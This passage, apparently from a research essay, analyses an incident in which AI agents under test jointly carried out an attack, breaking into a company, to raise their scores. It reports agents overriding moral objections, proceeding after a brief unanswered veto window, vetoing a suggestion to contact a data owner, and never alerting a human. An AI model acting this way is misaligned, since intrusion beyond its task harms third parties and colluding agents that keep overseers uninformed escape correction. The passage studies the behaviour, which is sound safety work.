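Moral objections seldom changed what the agents did. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part. Another asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as manipulation. The vetoing agent had probably joined the attack, so it seems to have objected to emailing a stranger but not to breaking into a company. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when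 nobody answered. No agent tried to alert a human, and only a handful considered it.

Wanting to pass a test was enough to motivate a serious attack, without any plan for the world beyond the test. That weakens the idea that an AI is safe as long as its values haven't merged. But we can't learn much from the incident about which values the agents had. A shard theorist could say that training gave them a value for high scores that was active during tests. Someone who expects consolidation could say that the agents had one goal, a high score, and pursued it even when that meant an attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is evidence against a goal of maximizing one's own score but fits a goal of raising scores in general.

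To separate these explanations, researchers would need to observe the same models when nothing was being scored. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the main model. They also didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They focused on about a week of activity, during which the agents argued about tactics and permission but had no occasion to reach or revisit a compromise among their own values.
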